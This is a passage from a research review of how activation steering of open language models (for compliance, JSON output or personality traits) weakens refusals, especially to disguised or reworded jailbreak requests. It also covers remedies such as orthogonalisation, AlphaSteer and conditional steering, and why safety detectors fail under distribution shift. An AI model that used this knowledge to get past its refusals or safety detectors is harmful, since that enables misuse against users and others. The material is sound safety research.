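Suppose the threshold for refusal is 3. A blunt harmful request scores 10, so its margin is 7. The same request in disguise scores 4, which leaves a margin of 1. If steering lowers both scores by 2, the model still refuses the blunt request but answers the disguised one. An operator who tested only blunt requests would see no change in refusals.

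Although real refusals may not depend on one score, the sketch explains why steering and jailbreaks are worse together than either is alone, since both reduce the same margin.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON

Xiong and colleagues studied the case of a developer who steers a model to make it more useful. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, three open chat models from 2023 and 2024. One steering direction, computed from 100 harmless instructions, was meant to make the models comply with innocent questions they would otherwise decline. Another was meant to make them answer in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The users in the experiment could send prompts but could not see or change the steering.

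Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests in all three models, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests, first as written and then through an automated program that repeatedly reworded them based on the model's answers. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful and relevant to the request.

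| Model and steering | Gain on harmless requests | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | Refusals fell from 2% to 0% | As written: 2% to 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | As written: 0% to 11.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | Refusals fell from 9% to 6% | Reworded: 77% to 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | Reworded: 77% to 88.75% |

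Compliance steering got Llama 3 8B to answer only two more harmless requests in every hundred, but it raised the number of harmful requests answered from about 8 to 154 out of 400. In Gemma 7B, refusals of harmless requests fell further, from 18% to 1%, but the steered model answered 93.5% of the reworded harmful requests.

Steering a model toward compliance also makes it comply with harmful requests, which is perhaps unsurprising. The JSON result is more worrying for an ordinary operator, because the direction weakened refusals in all three models even though a file format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues also tried two other rewording programs on Llama 2 7B, with only 50 requests. JSON steering raised the share of requests answered from 10% to 14% with one program and from 20% to 26% with the other. These increases amount to two and three requests, too few to rule out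 chance.

### The first words of the reply

Why would a file format matter? Xiong and colleagues start from a hypothesis by Qi and colleagues (2024) that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will normally go on to refuse, and one that begins by agreeing will normally go on to help. The probability of any answer is a product of two parts:

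P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a model opens with something other than a refusal 2% of the time, and 90% of those answers turn out harmful. It then gives a harmful answer 1.8% of the time. If steering raises the share of such openings to 40%, and 90% of those answers are still harmful, the rate of harmful answers rises to 36%. Steering toward JSON could have this effect because a JSON answer starts with a bracket instead of the usual apology.

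The researchers compared the next-token predictions of steered and unsteered models on 125 harmful answers that another model had written. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, the predictions differed most over the first few tokens, and then the difference fell and leveled off. This fits the explanation well, but it doesn't show that the early change causes the harmful answers.

Their other evidence is a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30. Compliance steering moved about 61% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of the map, and JSON steering moved about 58%. Such maps distort distances, so these shares don't measure the margin. The shares are also nearly equal, even though compliance steering weakened refusals much more.

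### Which traits weaken refusals

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of directions, for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. The tests used 100 harmful requests on six open models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of harmful requests answered by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

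A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect refusals. Sycophancy and openness generally weakened refusals, as one might expect, but so did self-awareness. In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering towards self-awareness raised the share of undisguised harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple disguise to the requests raised the share to 80%. Steering towards coordinating with other AIs made models refuse more, though the trait's name might suggest the opposite.

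Li and colleagues tested whether each direction's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction explained its effect on refusals. For one kind of disguised request, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. The same check failed for Ong and colleagues, even in Qwen 2.5 7B, but they used different directions and did not count successful jailbreaks. A similarity check that works for one set of traits and one kind of attack may not work for another.

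The paper also concludes that larger models are more sensitive, but the figures for the four Qwen models only partly support this. These figures give the average size of the change, in percentage points, across all traits and strengths.

| Model | Undisguised requests | First kind of disguise | Second kind of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
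| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The largest model changed least on undisguised requests, but all three larger models changed much more than the smallest on disguised ones. The 32B model did not consistently change more than the 14B one on disguised requests, and the same strength setting may steer one model more strongly than another. Still, the table clearly shows that a test without disguised requests would miss most of the effect in the larger models.

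In the Qwen models, steering towards self-awareness also made refusals of harmless requests rarer, while steering along a direction that pointed the same way as refusal made them much more common. An operator might welcome the fall in false refusals without realising that the same change had made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In a later paper, Li and Kasneci cite several other teams, including Goyal and Daumé (2026), that found similar losses of resistance to jailbreaks.

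### Safety behaviours that move together

Refusal is only one safety behaviour, and a model that keeps refusing may get worse in other ways. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured nine areas with 18 sets of test questions. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination or to suppress refusal, using five methods that differ in how they compute a direction and how they apply it. They call the unintended changes entanglement, and summarise them as

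entanglement = √(average of squared changes on the other tests)

If steering changes one test score by 20 points and leaves three others unchanged, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. Squaring gives large changes more weight. It also counts improvements and losses alike, so high entanglement doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous model.

Researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more accurate by steering it to stop contradicting the text it had been given. The steering left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased in its explicit judgements and worse at moral questions. This happened even though they applied the steering conditionally, meaning only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts they wanted to affect.

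Deliberately suppressing refusal consistently made social behaviour worse. The models flattered users more and did more to prolong conversations. Moral judgement and explicit bias got much worse in Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed in Qwen 2.5 7B, so suppressing refusal doesn't always have the same side effects. Shifts in political opinion were just as unpredictable, with steering against hallucination moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right.

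Of two methods for steering Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer unsupported claims, one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text and the other increased them. An operator therefore can't rely on a safety result obtained with a different method, even on the same model.

Reasoning scores, by contrast, moved by less than two points on average whatever the researchers steered, so normal reasoning scores are little evidence that safeguards are intact. The scores were good partly because, in the standard setup, the researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

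Conditional steering, which steers only the prompts a filter selects, usually gave a better balance than steering every prompt. It failed for bias because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

### Newer and larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Ong and colleagues included two Gemma 3 models from 2025, but tested their safety with borderline requests rather than a standard set of plainly harmful ones.

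*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger drop in refusals for two small Qwen3 models. Steering along a randomly chosen SAE feature cut refusals of harmful prompts on one test from 76% to about 1% in Qwen3-4B, and from about 42% to almost zero in Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology, so an incoherent answer would count as a failure to refuse. They interpret the drop as a sign that steering disrupted the models generally. The result shows that refusals can nearly disappear in a newer model, but not that the models gave harmful help instead.

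There is very little evidence on frontier models. Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shows that steering can weaken safeguards in a very large model, though the effect was modest. Nobody has published a comparable experiment in which researchers steer a current frontier model for tone or format and then count harmful answers. Newer models may have had better safety training and so start with a wider margin of safety, but this is a guess.

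### Removing the part of a direction that weakens refusals

If the damage comes from an overlap with refusal, an operator could try to remove the overlap and keep the rest. With r as the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the corrected steering vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r

This makes v' orthogonal (at right angles) to r. For example, if r = (0, 1) and v = (0.6, −0.8), then v' = (0.6, 0), which no longer has a component opposite to r.

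Li and colleagues tried this on all six of their models. It reduced the average disturbance to safety by roughly 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so most of the problem remained. They suggest that later layers may turn the corrected push back into one against refusal, or that refusal depends on more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. Several distinct directions can each control safety refusals on their own, about equally well, so a vector can avoid one and still push against another.

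Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much further by using an optimiser to find what to remove. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, searches for a single direction whose removal from the steering vector restores refusals. The removal must also keep the steered answers close to what they were before the correction, without making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

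The tests used vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, with harmful requests made both undisguised and through six kinds of attack. The table gives the average share of harmful requests answered, with the share for the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
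| Original steering vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Both Qwen models were safer with the corrected vector than without steering. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimisation. The optimisation measured refusal from only the first four tokens of each answer, and its success somewhat supports the idea that the opening words determine most of what follows.

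The intended effect mostly survived. On average, it was slightly stronger than before in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but it fell to about three quarters of its earlier strength in Qwen 2.5 14B when the researchers steered towards the traits. False refusals did not rise on ordinary instructions, but they rose by up to about 4 points, compared with the original vector, on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For one vector in Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points, and dropping both that limit and the requirement to preserve the steering effect raised them by 50.

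This is the best evidence so far that an operator can steer a model without losing the model's refusals. But it covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and mainly three traits that the researchers chose because they are easy to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the worst case remained nearly twice as high as without steering. An operator would need to run the search again for each new vector and then retest the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a retest before release and after any change to the vector, layers or strength.

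### Adding refusals only where they belong

Another approach leaves the original steering vector unchanged and strengthens refusals directly. Doing this on every prompt also affects harmless ones, as O'Brien and colleagues found with Phi-3 Mini. In Qwen3-4B, steering with an SAE feature for refusal raised refusals of harmful prompts on one test from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3% to 52%.

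Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid this by calculating a separate push for each prompt:

h' = h + a·Dh

The matrix D turns the current state h into a steering vector, Dh. D is chosen so that Dh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. A null-space constraint keeps Dh small for harmless prompts by letting D respond only to directions that those prompts hardly use.

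Suppose the harmless prompts in the training data have states such as (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), while a harmful one has (2, 1, 4). Only the harmful prompt has a nonzero third number. If D multiplies r by a quarter of that number, the harmless prompts get no push and the harmful one gets exactly r. In a real model, harmless prompts use every direction a little, so the researchers treat the least used directions as empty, and harmless prompts get a small push instead of none.

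AlphaSteer was tested on 100 harmful questions under seven kinds of jailbreak. The usefulness score in the table is an average over four tests, which cover mathematics, general instructions and harmless questions that sound harmful.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks stopped: no steering | 48.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Jailbreaks stopped: refusal added to every prompt | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
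| Jailbreaks stopped: AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Usefulness: no steering | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| Usefulness: refusal added to every prompt | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Usefulness: AlphaSteer | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |

On average, AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as steering every prompt toward refusal, and it left the model almost as useful as before. But in Llama 3.1 8B, it stopped only 63% of one kind of jailbreak. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know how well it works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

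AlphaSteer's constraint keeps it from pushing harmless prompts towards refusal. An operator who steers towards JSON has a related problem and needs to keep that steering from weakening refusals. Running both at once might work, but the JSON vector would change the activations that D takes as input, and the published tests add AlphaSteer to models without other steering.

The constraint also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In the example above, a new kind of harmless question with the state (2, 2, 1) would get a quarter of the full push towards refusal. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the matrix D has so many adjustable numbers that it can overfit when data are scarce, fitting the examples without learning the general pattern. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, D has almost 17 million entries per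 layer.

Their own method trains a small classifier at each layer to decide how strongly to steer each token. They report that it reduced toxic language more than AlphaSteer did and preserved more of the model's ability. They were comparing their own method with a rival and measured toxicity, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Their classifiers also have to learn from examples to recognise unwanted content, so a request unlike any of those examples could get the wrong amount of steering.

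## Prompts that differ from the ones used in testing

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in testing and those a model receives in use. It can cause a steered model that passed its tests to fail in two ways. The steering may lose its intended effect, so a model steered towards short answers might go back to long ones when a customer writes in Korean. Or the model may keep its answers short but stop refusing disguised harmful requests, even though it refused plain ones in testing. An operator will probably notice long answers but could more easily miss the lost refusals, because the answers are still the intended length.

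### How much the effect varies between prompts

Even prompts from a single source can respond very differently to the same direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this prompt by prompt. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, they computed a steering vector from the difference in average activations between the two answers. They then added it on questions they had held back, and measured

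m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

Here m is the model's next-token score for the target answer minus its score for the other option, so m is above zero when the target answer scores higher. Steering works on a question if it raises m. On several of the question sets, steering lowered m for almost half of the questions.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 such sets. The study used 250 questions from each set to compute the vector and 500 to test it. Steering raised m on average but lowered it for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

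An invented test with six questions shows how a good average can hide such reversals.

| Question | m without steering | m with steering | Change | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | +3 | Changes to the target |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | Changes to the target |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 | Stays on the target |
| 4 | −3 | −2.5 | +0.5 | Stays off the target |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Stays on the target |
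| 6 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Changes away from the target |

The average change is +1, and the model gives the target answer to four questions instead of three. Either figure alone would suggest that steering worked, even though it pushed questions 5 and 6 the wrong way. On question 6, it also stopped the model from giving the target answer. The answer to question 5 didn't change, so the one-third figure from Braun and colleagues probably overstates how often a user would see a difference.

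The average also depends on the mix of questions. In the table, m rises by 2 on average for questions 1 to 4 and falls by 1 on average for questions 5 and 6. If p is the share of live questions that resemble the first four, then

average effect = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

In the test, p is two thirds and the effect is 1. If p falls to one third in live use, the effect disappears, and if it falls further, steering does the opposite of what the operator wanted. This can happen even if steering has the same effect on each question as it did in the test. An operator should therefore find out what the reversed cases have in common.

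Tan and colleagues found one such common factor. In some sets, much of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or said yes or no. This happened even though they had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors. Customers rarely send labelled options, but the length or language of a message could conceivably have a similar effect.

Braun and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the training examples. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired answers. When these differences point in similar directions, steering tends to have a larger effect and fewer reversals. The same is true when the activations for the two kinds of answer separate cleanly along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) proposes both measures as a practical check. They take little compute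 because they don't require generating steered answers. But they are calculated from the training examples, so they can't detect a problem that arises only on new kinds of prompts, and the evidence for them comes from one model from 2023.

### Whether the effect carries over

Tan and colleagues next added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. They then applied vectors computed under different instructions. Across the sets of questions, the rank correlation between the effects under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A vector that worked well in the original test therefore usually still worked, though the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen.

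Steering vectors also tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, although this relationship was fairly weak. This is a drawback for operators, who usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not show by itself.

Newer results are moderately encouraging about whether the intended effect carries over to new prompts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested seven behaviours in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and fixed the layer and strength before looking at the final test questions. Effects on the tuning questions and the final questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. When Raj applied sycophancy steering to questions from other domains, the effect kept its intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions, clearly so in nine. Steering transferred less consistently from multiple-choice questions to free-form writing.

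Limits on damage held up less well than the intended effect. Raj chose steering strengths that kept accuracy on three standard tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of normal, then checked the settings on fresh questions. Only 37.5% of the settings kept both their effect and their accuracy with the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise, because showing that a loss is under 1 point takes a large test, and Raj used about 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test.

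Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, changed the language of the prompts. They compared 23 methods, including some that do not steer, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. After choosing each method's strength on English prompts, they tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Their measure of how well a method carries over is

retention = average improvement in the four other languages ÷ improvement in English

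If a method improves the score by 0.8 in English and by an average of 0.6 in other languages, its retention is 0.75. The score combines three grades: how clearly an answer expresses the intended concept, how well it addresses the request, and how fluent it is. An answer that gets zero for any of them scores zero overall. Low retention can therefore mean either that the intended effect disappeared or that it survived in a worse answer. Yang and colleagues report that the concept often still appeared while relevance and fluency declined, a decline that an operator who checked only for the concept would have missed.

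A vector can also have no effect in testing but change the model's responses to other prompts. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue that influenced its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions and much less on the questions used to compute the vector. Some vectors had no effect on their own training set but worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

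### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which steering changes the target behaviour and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, published in March, divide it into three parts:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its ability at unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity** means that it keeps a behaviour closely related to the target. If the target is to refuse fewer harmless requests, the related behaviour is refusing harmful ones.
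- **Robust specificity** means that it keeps that related behaviour on shifted prompts, such as disguised harmful requests.

The researchers tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. The researchers fitted each method on 256 examples and used another 100 to choose settings. Most evaluations used 500 test queries, but the test of disguised requests used 2,500, made by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 disguises.

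One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, should be especially unlikely to weaken justified refusals. It takes a direction for false refusals, subtracts the part that overlaps with a direction for justified refusals, and removes what is left from the model's activations. The table shows results for this method in Llama 3.1 8B. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that a separate classifier gave the answers.

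| Llama 3.1 8B | What the test checks | No steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless lookalikes answered | Target behaviour | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Harder lookalikes from another source answered | Target behaviour, shifted | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| MMLU accuracy | General specificity | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K accuracy | General specificity | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | Control specificity | 0.97 | 0.94 |
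| Safety on disguised harmful requests | Robust specificity | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The results above the last row look like a success. The model answered more harmless requests, including all of the harder ones from a source not used in training. Its exam scores barely changed, and its safety on plain harmful requests fell only slightly, by an amount chance could explain. An operator who ran only those tests would have released a model that was much easier to misuse.

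Safety on disguised requests fell from 0.55 to 0.30, a drop of 25 percentage points in absolute terms and 45% in relative terms. Goyal and Daumé give relative falls in their text, so their range of 35–55% for this model is a share of the starting value, not a number of percentage points. The next table gives both measures for the five methods.

| Model | Safety on disguised requests without steering | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
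|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.19–0.30 | 35–55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.05–0.18 | 8–30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.08–0.15 | 9–16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.60 | 0.10–0.16 | 17–27% |

Every method lowered safety in every model. The methods that reduced over-refusal the most also tended to lower safety the most, though not always.

Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent this. For the four methods other than partial orthogonalisation, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples, so that the vector would preserve justified refusals. The added examples contained only plain requests and gave little protection on disguised ones, where versions trained without them lost about as much safety.

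### A second case: trusting the supplied text

An operator with trustworthy users might not worry much about jailbreaks, because they are deliberate attacks. Goyal and Daumé's other experiment involves a more ordinary change in prompts. Many services search for documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. The model should follow those documents even where they contradict what it learned in training, and the researchers steered models to do so more often.

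One question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The model has learned that Arkansas did. If the supplied passage names Duke instead, the steered model should answer Duke. If there is no passage, or only one about the 1996 champions, it should still answer Arkansas.

With partial orthogonalisation, Llama 3.1 8B followed the changed passage 55% of the time, up from 35%. Without a passage, its accuracy hardly changed (49% to 46%). With a passage that was on a related topic but didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 24%. Steering had made the model rely more on whatever text it received, whether or not the text was relevant.

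All five methods had this problem in all four models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one method reduced accuracy on prompts with irrelevant passages from 25% to 1%. This 24-point drop is about the same as in Llama, but it is a relative drop of 96%. Search systems routinely return irrelevant passages, so an operator could encounter this failure without an attacker.

### Why disguised requests lose their protection

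Goyal and Daumé attribute the lost refusals to where requests lie in the model's activation space. In their two-dimensional map of activations at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, plain harmful requests lay apart from harmless ones, but disguised harmful requests lay much closer to the harmless group. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests is therefore likely to make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones too.

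Subtracting the overlap with justified refusals may not help. Suppose, for example, that the model refuses whenever two numbers in its activations add up to more than 3. The first rises with plain signs of harm, and the second with vaguer signs that something is wrong. The second causes the false refusals, so steering sets it to zero and leaves the first unchanged.

| Request | Before steering | Sum | After steering | Sum |
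|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless lookalike | (0.5, 3) | 3.5, refused | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, answered |
| Plain harmful | (4, 1) | 5, refused | (4, 0) | 4, refused |
| Disguised harmful | (1, 3) | 4, refused | (1, 0) | 1, answered |

After steering, the model no longer makes the false refusal and still refuses the plainly harmful request, so a test with only those two requests would reveal no problem. But steering may also weaken the model's refusal of the disguised request, which depended mainly on the same vague impression that caused the false refusal.

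The map is consistent with this account but does not prove it, because its two dimensions leave out most of the information in the activations. Two kinds of request that overlap on the map might be easy to tell apart along another direction. If so, better steering could separate them, as the main proposed remedies try to do.

### Tuning on shifted prompts

The obvious remedy is to include disguised requests when choosing the vector or its strength. Goyal and Daumé raise this option but warn that it may not work against new kinds of attack. Li and Kasneci's correction gives some reason for optimism, because it restored refusals against three kinds of attack that they had not used for tuning.

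An independent test of AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' method that calculates a separate push for each prompt, is less reassuring. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests for each model that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 close variants that kept the harmful purpose and ten harmless neighbours, five that copied the request's structure and five that reused its key words. A good repair should make the model refuse the variants and still answer the neighbours.

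In Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer raised refusals of the harmful requests and their variants from 31.2% to 87.7%, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 73.8%. Most of the lost answers were to neighbours with the same structure as a harmful request. Sheng and colleagues had reported almost no loss of usefulness in the same model, on tests that included harmless questions that sound harmful. The two results are compatible, because a harmless question can resemble a harmful one in form, vocabulary or topic, and a method tuned to handle one resemblance may fail on another.

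Tuning on shifted prompts is still worth doing because it can fix failures that the operator knows about. But good results on the prompts used for tuning are weak evidence that steering will work under the next shift. Testing for that requires a separate set of prompts, preferably of a different kind.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Another remedy leaves most prompts alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a method known as CAST that steers only when the activations match a chosen condition:

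h' = h + g·a·v, where g is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it does not

The detector uses a second vector, the condition vector, which the researchers compute from examples of prompts that should and should not trigger steering. While the model reads a prompt, the program measures how closely the model's activations line up with this vector and compares the result with a threshold. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering should start above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the program checked layer 7 and steered when the result was below 0.048.

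Lee and colleagues used the method to add refusals. They built the detector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and 4,050 ordinary instructions. They then tested it on 450 other harmful prompts and 500 other harmless ones.

| | Qwen 1.5 Chat | OLMo SFT | Hermes 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused: no steering | 45.8% | 53.1% | 19.3% |
| Harmful prompts refused: conditional steering | 90.7% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
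| Harmless prompts refused: no steering | 0.0% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused: conditional steering | 2.2% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

These are good results, but the harmful test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, so they involve little distribution shift.

The researchers also reversed the condition, so that the model refused everything outside one permitted subject. This worked on four categories that the detector had never seen, including gambling and financial advice, because a new subject does not match the permitted one. A detector for forbidden subjects, by contrast, may let a new kind of harmful request through. The reversed version worked less well when the permitted subject resembled the others, as with legal opinions, and it also refuses any harmless request outside the permitted subject.

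Steering to reduce over-refusal demands more of a detector than steering to add refusals, because a detector that wrongly fires on a harmful prompt makes the model less safe. When steering adds refusals, missing a harmful prompt only leaves the model as safe as it was without steering. Suppose that steering every prompt would make the model answer 25 more of every 100 disguised harmful requests, and that the detector wrongly fires on 40% of such requests. Conditional steering would then still add about ten harmful answers per 100 requests. The true number could be higher, because the requests that look most harmless to the detector may also be the ones that steering most easily gets the model to answer.

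### How the detector fares under shift

Canesse and colleagues tested conditional steering in four small open models, using the variants and neighbours described above. The first two pairs of rows are percentages of requests, and the last row is in percentage points.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and variants refused: no steering | 40.1 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
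| Harmful requests and variants refused: conditional steering | 82.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Harmless neighbours answered: no steering | 98.6 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| Harmless neighbours answered: conditional steering | 82.4 | 91.4 | 70.8 | 76.8 |
| Change in MMLU accuracy | −3.44 | −1.16 | −0.07 | −0.52 |

The method still helped, but it made far more mistakes than in the original tests, where it refused at most 6% of harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while its MMLU score hardly changed. MMLU tests general knowledge and contains few questions that look like harmful requests, so the detector rarely fires on it.

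Most of the harmless requests that steered Llama refused were structured like a harmful request, while most of those that steered Gemma refused shared key words with one. The detectors had apparently learned to respond to form or vocabulary as well as harm. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so error rates should be lower on ordinary traffic.

A detector can become much less useful when the proportion of harmful prompts changes, even if the prompts themselves stay the same. Suppose it fires on 90% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 97% of the prompts that trigger it are harmful. If only 1% of live prompts are harmful, that figure drops to 23%, and most of the steering affects harmless users. *GAPS* (2026), a newer method that decides neuron by neuron whether to steer, has a related limitation because it assumes that wanted and unwanted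 content are equally likely. The paper suggests that an operator who expects mostly harmless traffic could lower the assumed share of unwanted content, but it leaves studying this to future work.

Some detectors keep working when the prompts change. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model is about to mix up which item in its prompt goes with which, and triggers a correction to the activations. Without retraining the probe, the researchers tested it with new vocabulary, new surrounding text or more interfering material, and it still outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models. However, they made only one of these changes at a time, and the task was much narrower than recognising harm.

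Changes in the serving hardware's arithmetic also seem to be a minor problem for probes that read the prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that these probes still work when the operator changes the numerical precision or the number of requests processed together.

The evidence from frontier models concerns detectors used for monitoring rather than conditional steering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's main commercial models, found that probes struggled with very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A steering system that relied on a similar detector would probably have the same weakness.

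A detector can also look for unfamiliar prompts instead of harmful ones. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that compares each prompt's activations with those of a reference set and weakens the steering more for less typical prompts. With TruthfulQA as the reference set, steering averaged about 85% of full strength on TruthfulQA's own questions, between 16% and 50% on two other collections of factual questions, and 7% or less on school mathematics and MMLU.

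This gives the operator a sensible default, because the model returns to its unsteered behaviour on untested prompts. However, the intended effect fades there too, even on factual questions much like those in the reference set. The gate may also do little to limit steering on disguised harmful requests. If Goyal and Daumé are right that the activations for these requests resemble those for harmless ones, such a request could closely match the reference set and be steered at full strength.

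## Long conversations, combined interventions and model updates

Most steering experiments give a model one prompt, apply one vector and grade one reply. In a live service, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, several vectors may act on the same request, and the operator replaces the model from time to time. Any of these can change the effect of a vector that passed testing.

### How the effect carries forward

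In the attention step of each model layer, a token takes in information from earlier tokens. The serving software stores two vectors for every earlier token at every layer: a key, which helps determine how much weight the token gets, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. This key-value cache avoids recomputing the whole conversation for each new token. If an operator steers at layer 20, the layers above it compute their keys and values from the steered state, and the cache keeps them for the rest of the conversation.

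Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that the effects of steering spread up through the layers and forward into later tokens, while the operator keeps adding the vector at each new token. They argue that small pushes can compound into "oversteering". They offer this as the intuition behind their method, which changes the cache once, after the model has read the prompt.

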